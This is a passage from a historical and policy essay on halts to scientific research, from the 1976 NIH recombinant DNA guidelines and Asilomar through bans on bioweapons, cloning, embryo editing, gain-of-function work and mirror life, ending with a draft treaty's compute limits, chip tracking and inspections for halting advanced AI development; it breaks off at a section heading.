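The NIH issued its permanent guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* (NIH, 1976). They prohibited six kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism into the environment. Every other experiment needed two kinds of containment, described in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977).

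Physical containment had four levels. P1 was the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for procedures likely to spread droplets. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so air leaked in rather than out. In a P4 laboratory, researchers worked through gloves fixed to the walls of airtight cabinets.

Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which does not normally settle in the human gut, and plasmids unlikely to move to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists weakened the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to bile or dependent on a nutrient that is scarce in nature. They had to show in laboratory tests that no more than one in 100 million of the bacteria would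 preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria. If a researcher spilled all of it, the EK2 limit would allow the foreign DNA to survive in about ten of them. The physical barriers made a spill less likely. Unlike the backup generators at Fukushima, the physical and biological barriers should fail more or less independently, because a torn glove does not supply a weakened bacterium with its missing nutrient. It is therefore reasonable to multiply their chances of failure.

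The required combination depended on where the foreign DNA came from. These were some of the rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and put the unsorted pieces into *E. coli*:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants that are not toxic or diseased | P2 and EK1 |
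| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Suppose a biologist wants to study a chicken gene. A shotgun experiment with chicken DNA requires P3 and EK2, because some of the unsorted pieces might come from an unknown virus in the bird. If she first purifies the piece she wants to 99 percent and has evidence that it contains no harmful genes, she may relax either barrier by one step, to P2 and EK2 or to P3 and EK1. Or she can do the shotgun experiment at P3 and EK2, pick out the bacteria with the right gene and study them thoroughly. If they prove harmless, she can continue at P2 and EK1.

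The rules nearly halted work with human DNA again. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so shotgun experiments with human DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

NIH relied mainly on its grants for enforcement. Applicants had to estimate the hazard of their experiments and certify that they had the right facilities. A committee at the university examined the equipment, and NIH's scientific reviewers checked the applicant's judgement. Still, in 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of them to close this gap, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

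### The dispute in Cambridge

Many people outside the field thought the scientists should not have settled the matter alone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month.

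A board of outsiders had studied the evidence and come to much the same conclusion as the biologists, who could take this as vindication. The board's work also undermines the idea that the subject was too technical for the public. A second, local moratorium, which ended on schedule, had given ordinary citizens time to learn enough to decide.

### Testing the fear

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH directly tested the fear about tumour viruses. They chose polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice and causes tumours in newborn rodents, but does not appear to infect humans. NIH had been preparing P4 laboratories for "worst case" experiments like this. Time's *Doomsday* described one of these laboratories, a sealed trailer behind barbed wire.

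Rowe, Martin and their colleagues inserted the complete DNA of the polyoma virus into plasmids and phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They put these into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. Other mice received the phages or the purified DNA instead. Later the researchers tested the animals' blood for antibodies to polyoma, which would reveal an infection even in a mouse that looked healthy.

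None of the mice that ate the living bacteria became infected. Some mice did become infected when injected with phages containing two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, but these phages were far less infectious than polyoma itself. A mouse cell can cut one complete viral genome out of two joined copies, whereas the phage's own DNA interrupts the loop of a single copy. So the fear had some basis in biology, but putting the viral DNA into bacteria had made it much less dangerous.

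An experiment like this can't show that the risk is zero. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, the true infection rate could still be about 3 percent, since at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing no infections (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The researchers compensated by giving each animal far more bacteria than a careless worker would likely swallow. They also tested only one virus in one species, though they chose a virus that should have shown the danger if it existed.

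They published the results in *Science* in March 1979, after NIH had begun to relax its rules. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts had agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not make *E. coli* K-12 cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also put more outsiders on its own committee and required each local committee to have at least two members from outside the institution. It then revised the guidelines about every three months, mostly to loosen them. The first big relaxation therefore owed more to expert judgement than to Rowe and Martin's mouse experiments, which gave better support to the later ones.

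### Human insulin

In September 1978 Genentech, which Boyer had cofounded, and scientists at the City of Hope hospital in California announced that they had made human insulin in *E. coli*. American regulators approved it in 1982. Until then, people with diabetes had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle. Most insulin now comes from engineered microbes, as do many other drugs. Biologists also used the new methods to discover that the genes of animals and plants are often interrupted by stretches of other DNA.

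The Genentech group had built its insulin gene from chemicals, which avoided the strictest rules for natural human DNA. A rival team from Harvard, led by Walter Gilbert, used natural DNA and had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England, where it failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. The moratorium probably delayed insulin by a few months at most, but the later rules delayed researchers more.

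By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of different recombinant molecules without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard.

### Why the moratorium held

Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories could do these experiments in the early 1970s. Their leaders knew one another, and several of those with the most to lose from a halt signed the letter asking for it. Persuading ten groups to stop is much easier than persuading the thousands that existed by 1983.

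Most of the researchers also depended on public money. NIH supported much of the American research and some of the European. Berg's letter had no legal force, and in 1974 NIH had no rule for punishing researchers who ignored it. But scientists who needed their colleagues' approval for the next grant had a good reason not to annoy them. Commercial pressure was only beginning. In 1974, the universities of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter, applied for a patent on the basic technique. Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before Asilomar. Cobb thinks the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich if the patent application had become known earlier.

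The halt was also easy to bear. It covered two types of experiment, so biologists could continue most other work, including much recombinant DNA research. They had to wait seven months, rather than an unknown number of years, for a meeting early in 1975 that would decide what came next. The people at that meeting wanted to resume the experiments, so they were unlikely to extend the halt out of habit.

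Finally, biologists could study the danger without causing harm. They could measure how long bacteria survived, breed weaker strains, and test a mouse virus in a sealed room. Each result gave them grounds to tighten or loosen a particular rule. Without safe experiments, the two sides might have kept arguing from intuition for years.

It is impossible to tell from a single case which of these conditions mattered most, but small numbers and a short duration probably did, because they made cooperation easy even for scientists who thought the fear was exaggerated.

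### Criticism and the fiftieth anniversary

Scientists were judging the risks of their own research. Berg drew up the final list of invitees to Asilomar, nearly all of them researchers. Science for the People, which included working biologists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that such self-regulation can protect scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually creates distrust. The angry disputes that followed the conference support this argument, although the Cambridge board shows that wider participation could also calm a dispute.

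The organisers of the Asilomar meeting excluded deliberate misuse from the agenda, partly because the new Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with it. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch quotes in *Asilomar déjà vu?* (2025), points out that they also excluded ethical questions. A broader agenda might have prevented any agreement in four days. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was a worse danger than a laboratory accident, and the decisions made at Asilomar did not address it.

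Other critics think the whole exercise was unnecessary because the hazard proved so small. Fredrickson, who issued the NIH guidelines as the agency's director and so had a stake in the matter, replies that it is unfair to judge the conference by what people learned afterwards. He is partly right, but Anderson and a colleague had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, though participants had little time to absorb it. Experts did not judge the strain safe until Falmouth, more than two years later. The seven-month pause is therefore easier to defend than the strictness of the rules that followed.

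About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the anniversary. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elite's attempt to escape outside control. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) adds a fourth view, that the scientists took responsibility by declaring it in front of witnesses. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people worked with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and that a repeat is hard to imagine now.

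The anniversary meeting partly supported his view. The participants in 1975 had one limited question, which they could settle by a vote, while those in 2025 had five broad themes and produced 27 separate documents, each of which needed support from only about a tenth of the participants. The documents included a call to reject the idea that "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image molecules, is inevitable. Cobb concluded that no technology is inevitable, because people choose what to fund. He added that the time to decide is before a technology becomes a commercial product, and that for AI that time has already passed.

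### How each side uses the case

Supporters of a halt can say that ambitious scientists in several countries at once gave up experiments they badly wanted to do, without a law requiring it. This refutes the claim that curiosity makes stopping impossible. The moratorium is also a better example than Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos, because a whole field stopped rather than one man.

Opponents answer that the halt was short, narrow and always meant to end. In their view, biologists agreed to stop because they expected to start again soon, and the main result was an enormous expansion of the research. This is a fair objection to citing Asilomar to support a permanent ban or a decades-long moratorium. It has much less force against a pause of several months, such as the one the signers of the 2023 letter wanted from AI laboratories.

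Both sides tend to forget that some experiments did not resume in 1975. Copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens remained prohibited while the rest of the field went ahead, and NIH kept that prohibition in its 1976 guidelines. The ban was an example of what Kurzweil, more than twenty years later, called "fine-grained relinquishment", and it lasted longer than the 1974 moratorium.

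## Biological research that is banned or restricted

Governments and scientists have tried to stop several other kinds of biological research. Most governments have renounced biological weapons, and many prohibit human cloning and the birth of children from edited embryos. The United States has twice stopped funding experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Many biologists now want to prevent anyone from creating a type of organism that is not yet possible to make.

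### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited US research to defence. He extended the policy to toxins three months later. The army, which had run an offensive programme since the Second World War, destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Part of the programme's main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre.

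The United States government judged that the country would lose little by giving up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also feared giving poorer countries a cheap weapon to copy, which is the reason Joy later stressed. Field trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could work across very large areas, so they were not useless. But the country could easily do without them, so its decision is only modest evidence about whether it would give up a weapon it considered essential.

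The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may still grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and biologists gave up almost no peaceful work. But inspectors would have had a hard time telling permitted from forbidden work, since the same tank can produce a medicine or a weapon.

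The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries, including the United States and Russia, can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a weapons organisation disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but independent scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992.

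Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, revealed the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. The country's violation of the convention had lasted about as long as the convention itself when President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Inspections might have helped even if they had found nothing, because they can reassure a government's rivals that it is complying as well as catch cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had believed for years that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991, and defected the next year. In the stag hunt, a side that thinks the other is racing will race, and for two decades Soviet officials had no reliable way to find out that the United States had stopped. The Soviet military may well have wanted the weapons anyway.

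Negotiators spent more than six years drafting a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violators and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Joy had predicted such resistance the year before. The convention now has nearly 190 members but still has no inspectors. Most members have probably complied, but many never had the means or the wish to build biological weapons.

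### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg with its own nucleus removed. Newspapers soon predicted cloned people. The ecologist Thierry (2026) includes cloning in a list of technologies that societies have stopped or restricted. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, mainstream scientists treated it as off limits, and thirty years after Dolly there is no credible case of a cloned human.

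The bans on human reproductive cloning are national laws, and they have gaps. The United States has no federal statute against it, though several states prohibit it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asserts authority over any attempt. Diplomats at the United Nations tried to write a treaty but could not agree on whether it should also cover cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

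Clonaid, a company founded by members of a religious movement, announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born. It never allowed the DNA test that would have settled whether this was true. A secret clone would look like any other child, so the absence of a credible case does not prove that nobody has succeeded. But anyone who cloned a human for fame would have to prove it, which a DNA test could easily do.

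It is hard to tell how much of this restraint is due to the law. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai announced two monkeys cloned from fetal cells, after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. At that rate, human cloning would require about ten women for each surviving child. A person who wanted a copy of themselves would have to use adult cells, and the two monkeys the same team produced from adult cells soon died. Few doctors would take such a risk even if it were legal, and infertile couples have much better options.

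Countries have lost little from the bans for the same reason. Those that also prohibited cloning embryos for research lost more, because scientists hoped to use these embryos to grow tissue that matched a patient. Britain licensed this work while banning reproductive cloning. In 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary human skin cells into cells much like those of an embryo, which removed most of the need for cloned embryos and made the prohibition easier to keep.

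### Heritable editing of human embryos

An edit to an embryo's genes affects nearly every cell of the resulting person, including the eggs or sperm, so it can pass to later generations. The gene-editing method CRISPR made such changes much easier after 2012. The organisers of a 2015 international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues later reviewed national rules and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed them. In the United States, Congress forbids the FDA to consider applications for trials involving such edits, and must renew the ban in each year's spending law.

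He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos despite restrictions on the practice, aiming to make the children resistant to HIV. In November 2018, after a journalist found his trial in a Chinese registry, he announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born in 2019. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus during fertility treatment, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. The children therefore bore the risks of an untested procedure for very little benefit.

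Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, and gave two collaborators lighter sentences. It convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because China had guidelines against what they had done but no law that specifically made it a crime. A criminal provision covering it took effect in 2021.

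Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans. Some had advised him against them, but none told the public. A profession can therefore agree on a rule and still have no way of acting on a warning, which matters for any halt that relies on researchers to report one another.

The norm against creating babies from edited embryos has survived He Jiankui's violation of it. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, but the health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone further. No other scientist has credibly reported a birth from an edited embryo. He Jiankui's punishment probably helped deter others, as did the near-universal condemnation from other scientists, which left imitators little hope of the fame he had wanted.

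The rule currently does little harm to most families, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually test embryos and choose a healthy one. A few cannot, for example when both parents have two copies of the same harmful gene. The benefits of editing could grow if it became reliable enough to reduce the risk of common diseases.

Preventive, an American company whose backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be safe. The company says it will not move to births until the research supports them, though the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked for places where the law would allow the work. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on clinical use. The norm against such use has held while there was almost no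 money in breaking it, so the next few years will test it much harder than He Jiankui did.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Scientists sometimes alter a virus or bacterium to learn which changes would make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope to recognise dangerous strains early and to design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape and start the kind of pandemic the work is meant to prevent. These experiments are usually called gain-of-function research, though that term also covers many harmless experiments.

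In January 2012, a group of influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in some of their work. The pause lasted about a year. On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government paused new funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The funding pause was to last until officials had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy.

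The funding pause was narrow. Researchers could still study natural strains, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, and the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. HHS, the US health department, initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later put the number at 21 and said 10 had received exceptions.

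NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months. A new system of federal review replaced it. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some scientists were relieved and planned to resume their experiments. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, Collins said that the new policy was not a significant shift, because NIH had kept assessing and funding some of these experiments during the pause. The pause ended once its condition was met, which should reassure people who worry that a moratorium would become permanent by habit. However, about half the affected projects had received exceptions, which also made the pause easy to end.

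Whether the pause covered a project depended heavily on definitions. In 2016, NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat virus research it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. In 2021, it told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report one result immediately, as the grant required, but EcoHealth disputed this. NIH added that the viruses were too distantly related to the cause of Covid-19 to have started the pandemic. The agency had to rely on the researchers to tell it when an experiment was becoming the kind it did not want to fund.

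President Trump ordered a much broader halt in May 2025. According to an NIH notice reproduced by the University of Maine, the agency would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in other foreign countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend support for other such research at least until a new policy was in place. Some researchers welcomed tighter rules but feared that the order's vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the existing rules, but they took more than a year.

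The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, but the new policy can apply to any pathogen, depending on the outcome of the work.

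An experiment loses federal funding if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and is meant to produce, produces or carries a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. If it is unclear whether an experiment meets this definition, an independent board reviews it and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers who discover partway through that their work may meet the definition have to stop and report it within 24 hours.

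Enforcement relies largely on funding. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and a violation can cost them or their institution federal life-science funding for up to five years. The board may audit up to 25 percent of the statements that a project is not covered. If it audited the full 25 percent at random, a scientist who made four false statements would have a 32 percent chance of escaping any audit (0.75^4), and an audit might also miss the lie. Still, losing five years of funding is a severe penalty for most university laboratories.

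The policy's biggest gap is privately funded research. The government admits that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous research at every American institution. For now, it only strongly encourages laboratories without federal money to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity on a government list. Officials will instead monitor the combination of biology and AI.

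Much of the system was still unfinished in late 2026. Agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, but Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed NIH's as pending later that month. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* states that research flagged under the 2025 order remains paused until the agency sets its own requirements. By late November, the interim suspension had lasted more than eighteen months.

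US restrictions on high-risk pathogen research also affected work that few people expected them to cover. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said the new policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

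A hypothetical example shows why the boundary matters. If a group of experiments has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, stopping it saves 1,000 lives a year on average. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year. If stopping the tuberculosis projects kept that toll 0.1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, 1,200 more people would die each year, which is more than the number saved. Halting only the most dangerous experiments would have kept the benefit and avoided those deaths.

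Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that the 2026 policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The 2014 pause named three groups of viruses, so scientists could usually tell whether it applied to their work. The 2026 policy covers dangers that a list would miss, but researchers have to predict both what an experiment will do and how an official will judge it.

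### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins mainly from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

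*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, recounts that 38 scientists warned in December 2024 about the danger of mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. If mirror bacteria could find enough to eat, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. In *Science*, the scientists recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

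Some of the signers had been working towards a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received a grant for this work but gave up the goal after studying the risks. Like the biologists who signed Berg's letter in 1974, these scientists asked for a halt to work they had wanted to do. Another signer, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, has said that almost everyone agrees mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think.

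It is hard to decide at which step to stop research on mirror life. Medicines need mirror molecules, and better tools for making those molecules would also bring a mirror cell closer. Banning only the finished organism might come too late, when only one easy step remained, but banning the earlier steps would hinder useful chemistry to prevent a danger that may be decades away. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pushing to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. Others oppose a ban at this stage.

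The American policy of July 2026 takes the narrower approach. In a footnote, it counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. The policy does not mention mirror molecules. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror life research by September 2026, which leaves private laboratories largely free to pursue it.

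Mirror life is the closest precedent for halting a technology before it exists. Szilard also acted before anyone had built a bomb, but he wanted physicists to keep their results secret, not to stop working. The biologists of 1974 could already do the experiments they suspended. A halt this early requires few sacrifices, because no company depends on mirror bacteria and no army has any. But the halt is also untested. Two years without a violation is weak evidence that it works, since nobody could have made a mirror organism in that time, and ordinary progress in biology will make one easier to create even if nobody is trying to.

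The evidence will also be harder to get than it was for recombinant DNA. Rowe and Martin could test the worst case they feared on mice in a sealed room. Scientists can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but a full test would require the organism that they want nobody to make. The warning might therefore be mistaken in a way that no safe experiment could reveal, and a moratorium that can end only with compelling evidence of safety could last a very long time.

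### Why some of the bans held better

The five cases differ most in what a violator could gain and who would notice.

| Prohibited work | What a violator might gain | Who checks | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Military power | No international inspectors | A huge Soviet programme and some smaller ones |
| Human reproductive cloning | Notoriety, few customers | National authorities | No credible case |
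| Heritable embryo editing | Fame, perhaps a future market | National authorities | Three children |
| Making pathogens more dangerous | Knowledge and scientific credit | Funding agencies | Disputed cases |
| Mirror organisms | Nothing yet, cheaper drugs later | Funding agencies | None, and none yet possible |

Narrow bans on work with little commercial or military value held best, partly because there was less demand for the work. Cloning therefore shows that people can leave a possible technology alone, but not that a law could make them give up one they badly wanted. AI has great commercial and military value, so biological weapons are the more worrying precedent.

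The motive for a violation also affects whether anyone finds out. He Jiankui wanted recognition, so he had to reveal what he had done. The Soviet Union wanted weapons, so it kept its work secret, and it employed tens of thousands of people for nearly two decades without other governments being able to prove what it was doing. Concern for reputation may be enough to deter a scientist like He Jiankui, but a government with a military programme can itself provide scientists with money, laboratories and prestige.

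The consequences of a single violation vary just as widely. Three edited children did not spread their edited genes through the population or force other countries to edit embryos in response, so the norm against editing embryos could recover. A mirror bacterium that escaped and multiplied might make recovery impossible. The ban on mirror organisms would then have to prevent every violation, which none of the older bans has had to do.

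## How a halt to AI research could be enforced

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, gives the most detailed plan for enforcing a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. A technical body would run the system under a council. At first, the council's only members would be those two countries, each with a veto.

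The halt would end once the world had, among other things, strong controls against misuse and a field of alignment research with years of success. That could take decades.

### Limits on training

Training compute is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each chip performs per second and the number of seconds it runs. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, and a good developer might achieve half of that in practice. Sixteen H100s therefore reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week:

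16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 × 630,000 seconds ≈ 10^22.

At the same speed they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose their limits with this in mind.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only with methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
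| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests.

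For numerical limits, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships they already had. Neither precedent is entirely encouraging, since the test treaty took effect only in 1990, largely because the two governments disagreed about verification, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which much of the draft is modelled, limits the spread of a weapon that already exists. As a precedent for stopping something in advance, they cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons, but it bans using and transferring them, not developing them. They acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can adopt such provisions, not that the provisions will work.

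### Chips as a chokepoint

This plan would control chips much as nuclear controls restrict enriched uranium. Very few companies can make the thousands of chips that a frontier model needs. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on those processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that the chips need.

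Members would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and would halt production at any plant where they couldn't do this. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

Existing chips are harder to control. Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), move it to a declared site if necessary, and register it. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

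Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because a chip that runs a chatbot can also train a new model. The draft allows for cameras, measurements of power use, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Another method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training has required much faster connections than running a finished model does. With slow enough cables, a data centre can serve customers but can't train efficiently. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of that computation is running the model.

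Monitors built into the chips might eventually replace most inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitors that a government could not secretly defeat. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off. Permanent monitoring has precedents, since the United States already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. But governments will be more reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that hold military secrets.

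China also has its own chip industry, which Western suppliers can't shut off. Chip controls could therefore slow a Chinese project that broke the agreement, but not reliably stop it.

### Inspections and attacks on data centres

If a member suspected a secret project, it could ask for an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

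However, the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly the same flaw. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this. Blocking an inspection would also make the rival country more suspicious, but these safeguards are much less reassuring than an inspection.

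A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, even in countries that had never joined. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

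The precedents for enforcement by force are the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, would be much less believable, because both could respond with nuclear weapons whatever they had promised.

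### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

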